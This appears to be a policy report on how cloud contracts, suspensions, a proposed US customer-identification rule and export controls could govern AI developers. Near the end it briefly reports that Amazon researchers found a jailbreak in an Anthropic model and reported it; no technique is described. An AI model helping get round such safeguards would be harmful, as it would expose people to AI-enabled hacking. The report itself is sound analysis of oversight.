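Microsoft warns that its online services aren't designed for uses where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. A customer that uses them this way anyway must reimburse Microsoft for any resulting claims, even if Microsoft was negligent. For example, if a fault in Azure makes a hospital's software fail and a court orders Microsoft to pay $100 million, the hospital must reimburse the full amount. If the hospital has only $10 million, Microsoft bears the other $90 million.

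This arrangement makes sense where the customer can best prevent the harm. Microsoft can't test all the medical software that runs on its machines, but a hospital can insist on a backup system. The arrangement makes less sense for faults in Microsoft's own service, or for dangers that the provider can see and the customer can't. An indemnity from a rich customer gives a provider less reason to look for those dangers, because the customer will pay.

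A contract between a cloud provider and its customer can't remove the rights of a victim who never signed it. Someone injured by a dangerous model could still sue the provider if the law allowed it, and the provider would then seek reimbursement from the customer. So when legislators make providers liable for AI harms, developers may end up bearing much of the cost. That could suit legislators who mainly want to change developers' behaviour, but it would do less to make providers watch their customers.

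Microsoft's contract terms also let it change or withdraw an online service in a country whose government imposes a requirement that doesn't apply to businesses generally and makes the service hard to run without changes. An AI safety law could easily meet both conditions. If Microsoft withdrew a service, it would refund customers' prepayments for the period after the withdrawal, but they would have to find another supplier. The clause lets Microsoft credibly threaten to leave a small market rather than comply, though leaving a large one would cost it far more.

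### Why hosted models get closer supervision

Providers claim more power over the models they run for customers than over the machines they rent out. AWS has a separate Responsible AI Policy, and Microsoft has a code of conduct for its AI services. Microsoft may use automated classifiers to look for violations and may limit a customer's access if it has a reasonable basis to think one has occurred. Google can log suspicious prompts.

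Providers can therefore have less oversight of more powerful models. A small company that asks a hosted model suspicious questions may trigger an automated check within moments, but CoreWeave has agreed in writing not to look at what OpenAI does on its machines, even if OpenAI is training a far more powerful model. The difference is also partly technical, because a provider has to process prompts to run a hosted model, while a developer on bare metal can keep its work private.

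A provider also controls which hosted models it offers. AWS's standard agreement lets it end a customer's contract immediately if AWS's relationship with a technology supplier ends. This clause could plausibly apply to a model developer. Customers who had built products on that developer's model would then have no contractual right to the 12 months' notice that AWS normally gives before it drops an important feature.

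### Amazon and Parler

AWS used its suspension powers against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, in January 2021. Over several weeks, it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account the next day. Parler planned to use volunteers to remove violent posts, but AWS didn't believe this would work.

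Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She noted that Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules, and found that the contract let AWS act without waiting 30 days. This was a preliminary ruling, and Parler later dropped the federal case, so the court never held a trial.

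AWS lost a modest customer, Parler, and won an early court decision. Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with another host. The case suggests that courts will let a provider enforce clear terms quickly, at least where the violation is well documented. AWS's current use policy also lets it consider a customer's processes for preventing violations, so it could apply similar reasoning to an AI company with poor safeguards.

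Proving a contract violation would be harder with AI than with Parler, because anyone could read Parler's posts, while a developer training a dangerous model doesn't publish the evidence.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025, the Guardian and its reporting partners revealed that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft employees had already protested the company's work for Israel. An earlier review had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, but the company had acknowledged that it couldn't see everything its customers did.

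This time Microsoft examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, without reading the unit's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, explaining that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

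The investigation shows that billing records and emails can be enough to act on, even if the provider has promised not to read customers' data. But Microsoft needed outside help to know what to look for. Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get from its customer's files. A regulator that relied on providers would need whistleblowers or inspectors who could point the providers to the right account.

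Microsoft gave up the revenue from those services but kept its cybersecurity work for Israel. The withdrawal came too late to secure the recordings. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved them out of the Dutch data centre in August, within days of the first report. An AI developer could easily copy a finished model elsewhere during a provider's seven-week investigation.

### The clouds that kept selling Claude

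In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the US military's use of Claude, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

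All three companies said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the designation allowed this, and Microsoft also supported Anthropic's challenge in court.

The providers' decision protected a developer that was defending its own safety limits, but it was also very good for business because it preserved their fees from reselling Claude. They risked annoying an important government customer, though they limited that risk by excluding military work. We can't tell from their response what they would have done if protecting Anthropic's restrictions had been expensive. But large providers will evidently read a government measure narrowly when their income depends on it, and they could do the same with a safety rule.

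### Would the public know if a provider had suspended a frontier developer?

No provider in these disputes cut off a frontier developer because its models were unsafe. Even if no provider has ever publicly done so, some may have had cause to. CoreWeave couldn't suspend OpenAI over unsafe models, and a provider that doesn't look for dangerous training is unlikely to find any.

A provider might also act without telling anyone. CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed to keep the existence of their contract confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to publish it. A provider could stop one training job for a few days without the AI company's users or investors noticing, though a long suspension of a company as large as OpenAI would be hard to hide from them. It could also hold back new capacity or decline to renew a contract, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was safety, price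 or a shortage of chips.

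## What happened when the US proposed that cloud providers identify their AI customers?

Cloud contracts generally let a provider hand over customer information when the law requires it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that were training a large AI model. Amazon, Microsoft and several industry trade associations objected to much of it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the AI reporting requirement was based, and no final rule was known to have been issued by late 2026.

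### Two executive orders

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to address foreign hacking rather than AI. Hackers abroad were renting American servers to steal data or attack infrastructure, then switching to new servers before investigators could trace them. Some went through foreign resellers, which rent capacity from American providers and may keep no record of their own customers. Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

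The Department of Commerce (2021) asked for public comments that September and received 21. Commenters generally accepted identity checks, although some doubted they would stop skilled attackers, and most worried about the cost. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, called the checks on foreign customers "particularly problematic" in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021). The department then took 28 months to publish a proposed rule.

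In its May 2023 blueprint for governing AI, Microsoft suggested applying the banks' know-your-customer principle to AI. Any company that dealt directly with a customer, including a cloud provider, would have to know who that customer was, at least for sensitive uses of a powerful model. The blueprint also proposed that governments license highly capable models and the data centres that run them.

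Egan and Heim cited Microsoft's support when they proposed a fuller scheme later that year. They worried, among other things, that Chinese companies could rent American chips they weren't allowed to buy, a gap the later Remote Access Security Act would address through export law. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud access, which they thought would reduce American providers' market share and push China to develop its own technology. They preferred to identify the largest customers and restrict only those that posed a serious risk.

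President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave Commerce 90 days to propose requiring providers to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. Commerce combined the two orders in a single proposal, published 91 days after Biden signed the second.

The result differed from Egan and Heim's scheme in ways that matter for AI safety.

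| | Egan and Heim | Commerce's proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose identity to verify | Customers above a compute threshold | All foreign customers, however small |
| American AI developers | Covered if above the threshold | Not covered |
| What to report | Customers that match the government's high-risk profiles | Foreign customers' large training runs |
| Size of a reportable run | A number of operations, revised regularly | For the department to define later |
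| A company's own AI training | Could be added | Not covered |

The proposed rule would not have required cloud providers to report training runs by OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American companies. Executive Order 14110 separately required developers to report to the government themselves. The rule would therefore have given the government no second source of information about either company. A California bill from the same year contained a similar clause that applied regardless of the customer's nationality.

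### What a provider would have had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required every provider to have a written customer identification programme. If a French AI company wanted to rent chips from AWS, for example, AWS would have had to obtain the company's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number before opening the account. It would also have needed the names of the people who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it, and would later have had to record the IP addresses from which the customer managed its account.

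Under the proposal, AWS could choose how to verify these details, using documents or other evidence, but it had to reach a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Its programme had to specify when it would refuse, restrict or close an account because it couldn't identify the customer. AWS also had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

American customers didn't need the same verification, but AWS would first have to establish that they and their owners were American. The rule also covered far more than AI computing. It applied to rented servers of any size, including free trials, and the department interpreted it to include content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users.

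Each year, a provider would have had to certify to the department that its programme was up to date. It would also have had to list its foreign resellers, report how many foreign accounts it hadn't verified and describe the tools it used to detect large AI training runs. These descriptions would have shown the department which providers had workload classifiers and which had made little effort to detect such runs.

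Once a provider knew about a deal that could lead to a reportable AI training run, it would have had 15 days to file a report. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected its model weights, and any relevant security breaches in the previous four years. Because even a proposed deal could count, the department might have learned about a run before it began.

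One of the department's examples described an investment like those the hyperscalers have made in AI developers. In it, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays part of the money as credits for its own cloud. The company would have had to file a report if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train a reportable model.

The rule's definition of "knowledge" included deliberately avoiding the facts, which would have made it harder for a provider to escape punishment by not looking for violations. It is less clear how the definition would have applied to a provider that had promised not to examine a customer's work, as CoreWeave later promised OpenAI. The department might have treated such a promise as deliberate avoidance, while the provider could have called it ordinary confidentiality.

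Providers would also have to police their foreign resellers. Each reseller would need its own identification programme, and the provider would have to send the department a copy within ten days of a request. A provider that knew a reseller hadn't corrected a failure would have 30 days to end the relationship. It would also have to suspend any reseller that persistently failed to report large training runs.

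Filing a report wouldn't have stopped the training. The department could have ordered providers to refuse or restrict certain accounts, but only if it found that a foreign person had repeatedly used American cloud services for cyberattacks or supplied them to attackers, or that a country had many such people. Providers would then have had at least 180 days to comply, which is long enough for a 90-day training run to finish.

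### The exemption and the penalties

A provider could ask the department to exempt it from the identity checks if it had an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. Under such a program, the provider would have to list warning signs of cyberattacks, monitor accounts for them and respond to any it found, with oversight from senior managers. The department would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helped law enforcement and shared threat information with other companies. The department could withdraw the exemption at any time.

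The exemption didn't cover the AI reports, which was sensible. A provider may notice an account that sends out malicious traffic, but a customer that rents thousands of chips, pays on time and trains a model does nothing obviously suspicious.

The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Deliberate violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

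Linking the fine to the transaction would have made it a serious deterrent even for very large deals. As before, a purely profit-minded provider reports if its lost profit is less than p × F, the chance of being caught times the fine. If the deal is worth V and the provider's profit margin is m, its lost profit is at most mV and the maximum fine is 2V. Reporting therefore pays when

mV < p × 2V, or p > m ÷ 2.

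Renting 38,000 H100 chips for 90 days at $3 an hour costs about $246 million, so the maximum fine would be twice that, or about $492 million. With a 40% margin, the provider would have $98 million in profit at stake, and a 20% chance of being caught would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. The provider would often have less to lose, because the customer could continue training after the report. But if the customer left for good, the provider would also lose profit on future deals, which the fine might not reflect.

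### Who objected

The Commerce Department received 522 submissions, according to a law firm's summary, Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Trade press reports, such as Friedman's *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, put the figure at nearly 500.

Amazon told the Commerce Department that the proposed rule would be ineffective and could drive customers away (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). Microsoft wanted the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024).

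Several trade groups made similar arguments. BSA (2024), which represents software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, filed an unusually detailed comment. NetChoice (2024), whose members include Amazon and Google, wanted the government to enforce existing laws before adding AI-specific ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's original order. The i2Coalition (2024) also had serious concerns, though it spoke mostly for small and medium-sized internet companies, which don't necessarily share a hyperscaler's interests.

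Some of the criticism came from groups outside the industry, though some of these had ties to it. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties organisation that accepts donations from technology companies, focused on privacy. So did GNI, a coalition that includes Google and Microsoft as well as human rights groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) examined the exemption, drawing partly on advice from industry. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), which describes itself as independent, was concerned for people who rent servers to store their own documents and photos.

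| Objection | Raised by industry | Similar concerns elsewhere | What could test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Microsoft, BSA, NetChoice, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Consumer Choice Center | Number of new accounts and staff time per check |
| Lost customers | Amazon, BSA, NetChoice | Egan and Heim, about a ban on Chinese access | Foreign sign-ups before and after checks begin |
| Privacy and legality | BSA | CDT, GNI | A court case, for the legal question |
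| Ineffectiveness | Amazon, Microsoft, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Institute for Security and Technology | Rates of abuse with identity checks and with monitoring |
| Scope | Microsoft, BSA, NetChoice | Egan and Heim had proposed a compute threshold | The number of customers each version would cover |

### Would the checks have been expensive?

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that compliance would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because the bureau didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate assumed 25 providers, and the high estimate added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the US, although most of them probably don't resell cloud computing. The cost per company is about $10,800 at the low end and $93,500 at the high end.

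The low estimate is implausible even on the department's own assumptions. The department expected each identity check to take an employee 20 minutes on average. At $100 an hour, close to the rate it used for its own reviewers, a check would cost about $33. The low estimate of $270,672 would therefore pay for only about 8,100 checks a year across the industry, and one large provider might easily open more foreign accounts than that. The high estimate would pay for about 5 million checks.

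BSA was also right that providers couldn't limit the checks to foreign customers, because they would first have to find out which customers were foreign. It said this would mean reviewing documents in many languages and tracing the owners of companies that posed little risk.

These sums are small for a hyperscaler, though. The department's high estimate for the whole industry is less than 0.1% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026. The objection is much more convincing from a small hosting company, for which $93,500 might be a large part of its annual profit. The department refused to exempt small companies because it feared that attackers would use them instead. It could still have exempted them from the AI reports without much risk, since they don't have enough chips for frontier training.

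### Would customers have moved abroad?

The department's estimate left out lost sales, which could have mattered far more to providers than paperwork. According to Friedman, Amazon warned that customers might move to foreign clouds or to their own, less secure computers. BSA predicted that customers would choose a foreign provider if an American one made them wait for verification, and it wanted providers to be allowed to open accounts before completing the checks.

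This is plausible for a small European business that needs a few servers and can choose among many suppliers, but much less so for a company that needs tens of thousands of AI chips. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a foreign developer planning a frontier training run would have few other suppliers. A few days of identity checks would add little to the time it takes to negotiate such a contract.

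Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt similar standards partly because they took seriously the risk that US providers would lose customers to foreign competitors. If Britain, Japan and the European Union had required the same checks, customers would have gained little by moving. The Commerce Department couldn't make other countries do this through a domestic rule, but it could have applied its own rule first to the largest AI customers, who were the least able to leave.

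### Would the reports have been legal?

The Stored Communications Act limits what an online service can tell the government about its customers. As CDT pointed out, the government normally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain subscriber records. The AI reports would have automatically given Commerce the names, payment details and IP addresses of customers. SIIA (2024), another technology trade group, argued that an executive order can't override an Act of Congress and that none of the Act's exceptions applied.

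This was probably the most serious objection, and it didn't depend on what the reports would cost. But it mainly concerned the AI reports and other disclosures to the department. Providers would normally have kept the identity records themselves, and investigators could have requested them through the usual legal process.

Commerce might have been able to solve the problem by requiring customers' consent. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose records if the customer agrees, so a provider could have asked for permission before renting out enough chips for a large training run. A court might not have accepted consent that the customer had to give to get the service, but the rule never took effect, so no court considered the question.

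SIIA also argued that continuously logging foreign customers' IP addresses would be illegal without a court order, because federal law restricts devices that record who is communicating with whom. This argument seems weaker, because providers already collect IP addresses to run and protect their services. But a government order to collect them for investigators could raise different legal questions.

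The privacy objections were practical as well as legal. GNI and CDT feared that providers would accumulate large amounts of personal information, which CDT said would attract attackers. BSA proposed keeping the records for at most 90 days instead of two years. That would reduce the damage from a theft but make the records almost useless for some AI investigations. If a foreign developer closed its account after training a model and someone used the model in an attack six months later, the provider would already have deleted the records.

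### Would identity checks have worked?

The department knew from the 2021 comments that skilled attackers might evade the checks. The Institute for Security and Technology also described drawbacks to identifying customers and saw potential in the exemption for providers that monitored for abuse. Several trade associations preferred this approach in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024).

Monitoring has a clear advantage over identity checks against hackers. A criminal with a stolen identity can pass a check, but still has to do something suspicious to carry out an attack. Monitoring can also catch American criminals, whom the proposed checks would mostly have missed.

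The argument is weaker for frontier AI. Someone who uses a stolen identity to rent one server may go unnoticed, but a customer that wants 38,000 chips has to negotiate with sales staff and pay hundreds of millions of dollars, so the provider can investigate it thoroughly. The department also recognised that monitoring for cyberattacks doesn't reveal who is training a powerful model.

Most of the industry's complaints about the exemption were reasonable. The department hadn't said exactly what a programme must include, how long approval would take or how a provider could appeal. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted minimum standards, enough time to set up a programme and a fair process before the department withdrew an exemption. BSA suggested that companies with recognised security certificates should qualify without a formal application. This would have saved time, but it would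 have let a provider skip the identity checks before the department had assessed how well it dealt with abuse.

### Was the rule too broad?

BSA's complaint about scope was strongest on AI. Commerce wanted providers to report models that could help with cyberattacks, "social engineering" or disinformation, among other things. Almost any capable language model can help with social engineering, for example by writing a convincing fraudulent email. The department planned to narrow the requirement with technical conditions but hadn't published them, so providers couldn't tell which training runs they would have to report.

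BSA suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110. It admitted that this would miss powerful smaller models and include some customers who used large amounts of compute for other purposes. BSA said providers couldn't tell these purposes apart. That was an exaggeration even in 2024, and the 2026 experiments with chip readings and power meters make the claim harder to defend.

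Two of BSA's other suggestions would have seriously weakened the AI reports. One was to exclude platforms on which customers use the provider's own software tools, even if the provider also supplies the underlying chips. That might have excluded managed services for training AI models. BSA was worried about companies that sell ordinary business software, but the exclusion it drafted wasn't limited to them.

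It also wanted customers, not providers, to file any reports. Providers would then not have to disclose customer records, but the department would again have to rely on what developers said about themselves. The US could also have difficulty punishing a developer with no staff or property in the country.

BSA's idea of dealing with the two orders separately was better. Identity checks for every foreign customer raised cost and privacy problems that had little to do with AI. A separate AI rule could have covered a few very large customers without affecting small hosting companies.

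### Did Microsoft change its mind?

Microsoft supported know-your-customer rules for AI in 2023 and objected to a know-your-customer rule in 2024, but the two proposals were quite different. Microsoft's blueprint concerned powerful models and sensitive uses. The Commerce Department's rule would have made Microsoft verify every foreign customer that rented a server, even if the customer had nothing to do with AI.

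Friedman reported that Microsoft, in its filing, asked the department to collect less information and focus on what would be most useful. BSA, which Microsoft belongs to, still said that know-your-customer rules could "play an important role" if they targeted the most capable models. Both positions are compatible with what Microsoft said in 2023.

They are also consistent with Microsoft liking regulation better in principle than in practice. In 2023 it could gain a reputation for responsibility by supporting the general idea, without accepting any specific burden. The proposed rule involved paperwork, delays and fines. BSA wanted customers to do the reporting, which suggests that some providers might have resisted even a narrow duty. But BSA speaks for dozens of companies, so its comment doesn't prove what Microsoft thought.

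Commerce never proposed a rule that covered only customers capable of frontier training and required their cloud providers to report them. Such a rule would be a fairer test, because opposing it would be much harder to reconcile with Microsoft's blueprint.

### Why was there no final rule?

The Commerce Department stopped taking comments on the proposed rule on 29 April 2024. The law firm Akin expected a final rule and was unsure only whether the department would narrow it. The Biden administration didn't finish the rule in the almost nine months it had left.

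Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, removing the presidential instruction behind the AI training reports and the main basis for making foreign resellers verify their customers. Order 13984 remained, so Commerce could still have required identity checks. Commerce might also have kept some checks on resellers' customers, because Order 13984 covers people who sublet cloud services. But it doesn't mention AI training, so using it to demand reports on training runs would have been legally risky.

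The change of government is therefore a well-supported explanation for the loss of the AI reports, but it doesn't fully explain what happened to the rest of the rule. The identity checks came from Trump's own order, and his second administration could have finalised them at any time. The public record doesn't show whether it disliked the cost to business, agreed with the industry's objections or had other priorities.

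There is less evidence that lobbying stopped the rule. The companies opposed much of it and no final rule followed, but that would also be true if their comments had made no difference. The department was already slow before the 2024 comments arrived, taking 28 months to get from its first request for comments to a proposal. The second stage was at least as difficult, because the department had to consider over 500 submissions and a possible conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

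The comments could still have mattered by delaying the rule. Commerce had to deal with the legal objection and define a large AI model before it could safely finish the rule, and any time this took brought it closer to the change of government in January 2025. If the department was still working on the rule then, Amazon and Microsoft didn't have to persuade officials to abandon the AI reports.

Internal records could show how much the lobbying contributed. If Commerce had a final rule ready in 2024 and senior officials held it back after meeting cloud companies, that would be strong evidence of industry influence. If staff were still working through the comments when Biden left office, the election would be a better explanation.

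## What happened when export controls reached cloud access and hosted models?

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which proposed the unfinished customer-identification rule, also runs these controls. For years the controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips, but generally not from renting them. In June 2026, after a warning from Amazon, the department used export-control law against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took them offline worldwide. In November the department restricted remote access to chips in foreign data centres.

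### Why renting a chip wasn't an export

When a Chinese company rents an Nvidia chip in a Singapore data centre instead of importing it, only data crosses the border. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that a company renting out computing power isn't the exporter of whatever a customer creates with it and sends abroad. In 2014, BIS advised that letting people use software in the cloud isn't an export as long as they don't download it. The 2014 opinion matters for hosted models because people who use Claude through a website never download the model.

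These opinions answered specific questions and left some exceptions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in 2025 that providing chips to train AI models could require a licence if the models might help Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. But a Chinese company with an ordinary commercial purpose could usually rent chips that it wasn't allowed to import.

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips on AWS through a Chinese intermediary. Reuters found the deal in Chinese procurement documents. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the case as evidence that the US government can't see what happens on commercial clouds. AWS said it complied with the law, and under BIS's opinions it probably did.

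The purchase was small, at about $28,000. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent one eight-chip machine for about seven weeks, which is far too little to train a frontier model. A scheme that checked only the largest customers would have missed the purchase.

Many such rentals could add up to a lot of compute, though. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would increase its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%, which implies it has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents from other sources.

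### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled items. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate didn't act on it. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The Act wouldn't itself stop anyone from renting a chip, because BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses needed a licence. The House version gives BIS a lot of room. It covers anything subject to US export rules if the Commerce Secretary decides that a foreign person's use of it could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. It also covers negligent access, so a provider that never asked who its customers were might not be able to plead ignorance.

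Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a narrower version in December 2025. It applies only to infrastructure as a service provided to customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| Use of controlled American technology | House text | Senate text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese developer rents machines and installs its own training software | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence |
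| The same developer trains a model with the provider's own software tools | BIS could require a licence | Not covered |
| A user in China asks a hosted American model a question | Probably covered | Not covered |
| A German developer rents machines | Covered if the Secretary finds a serious risk | Not covered |

IAPS wants the Senate to cover managed training platforms, because a Chinese developer could otherwise avoid the law by using a cloud provider's tools. BSA's suggestions for the 2024 rule might have created a similar gap.

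The Senate still hadn't passed the bill by 17 November 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Mint also relayed a CNBC report that Nvidia had warned its customers about the bill, because both Nvidia and those customers could face legal action if Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The hyperscalers' positions are harder to establish, because American lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed with officials but don't have to reveal which side it took. A hyperscaler could lose some Chinese customers under the bill, but the bill could hurt Asian competitors more if they depend on renting to China. The Senate version would have the Commerce Department hold a roundtable with industry about privacy, costs and licensing, according to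 PolicyRisk's *Remote Access Security Act*, so providers could still influence the details after losing a vote.

A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Two House members introduced it in June 2026 (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). It might help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears breaking privacy law. Because the bill has no penalty for failing to report, it would do little about providers that prefer to keep the customer.

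### BIS restricts renting without waiting for Congress

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. It announced a remote-access rule anyway on 15 November 2026. The rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it's unclear whether BIS has the legal power to impose the whole rule.

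The rule regulates how chips are used after they leave the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs a licence, even an operator that had no part in importing the chips. This requirement also applies to American cloud companies' foreign data centres.

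The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 34% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule is therefore much too broad to be a test for frontier training, and makes more sense as a limit on the total computing power China can get.

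Exporters must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a violation. This addresses the problem of providers that choose not to check their customers, at least when they need more chips. But the rule applies only when there is an export, so it doesn't obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Shenzhen University deal might still be legal if the chips were in an American data centre.

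The rule gives American cloud companies an advantage. Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, whatever they plan to do with them, but companies with American headquarters don't, provided their supplier reports the shipments to BIS. AWS could therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. In 2023, it banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the ban didn't expressly mention renting, so many companies in the region may be surprised that it applied to them. WilmerHale explains that BIS applies the ban when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia has told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents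 more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies, a limit close to BIS's.

### Nvidia and the hyperscalers want different rules

Nvidia earns money when anyone buys its chips, including foreign cloud companies that compete with AWS and Microsoft. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% after American export controls took effect. A billing address doesn't show where the chips went, but the increase suggests that Nvidia had a lot to lose from tighter controls in the region. The hyperscalers' interests are more mixed, because export limits could leave more chips for them but also restrict where they can build data centers.

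The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, and added controls on the weights of some closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) described. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they met security standards and kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States. They could put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one country outside a group of close allies. A provider with a million chips, for example, could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

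Nvidia attacked the rule because it would have limited sales to most of the world. Oracle, which was expanding abroad, also opposed it strongly. Microsoft was more accommodating. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January 2025 that the company could comply, but in February he asked the Trump administration to drop the numerical limits and keep the security standards. That would have suited Microsoft, which could have built as much as it liked while smaller competitors struggled to meet the standards.

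In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. It didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

The GAIN AI Act divided the companies more clearly. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Microsoft supported it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that staff from Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff they supported it too. Nvidia opposed it, arguing that its sales to China weren't depriving American customers of chips.

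Under the proposal, Amazon and Microsoft would have moved ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for scarce chips, while Nvidia would have lost sales or at least some freedom to choose its customers. Congress left the proposal out of the defence act it passed in December 2025. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the licensing policy for exporting certain chips to China and Macau, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

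Amazon's and Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act shows that cloud companies will back restrictions on AI chips when someone else bears most of the cost. It is only weak evidence about whether they would support a rule that slowed their own largest customers.

### Amazon reports a problem with Fable

Amazon faced a choice closer to that one in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as a safer version of Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking skills. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic.

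*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which relies partly on two sources familiar with Amazon, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. By this account, the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

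Amazon had a large financial interest in saying nothing. At Anthropic's latest valuation of $965 billion, a 15% stake would lose about $1.4 billion on paper for each 1% fall in the valuation. Amazon's decision to report is therefore evidence that a part-owner may tell the government about a danger despite the cost.

Amazon's decision to speak up isn't strong evidence that it would report a hidden violation, though. Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak, and anyone with access to Fable could have found it. Amazon didn't have to reveal anything it had learned from running Anthropic's machines. It may also have had commercial reasons to speak up, since it sells its own models and has many customers who could suffer from AI-driven hacking. And Jassy may not have expected the government to respond so drastically.

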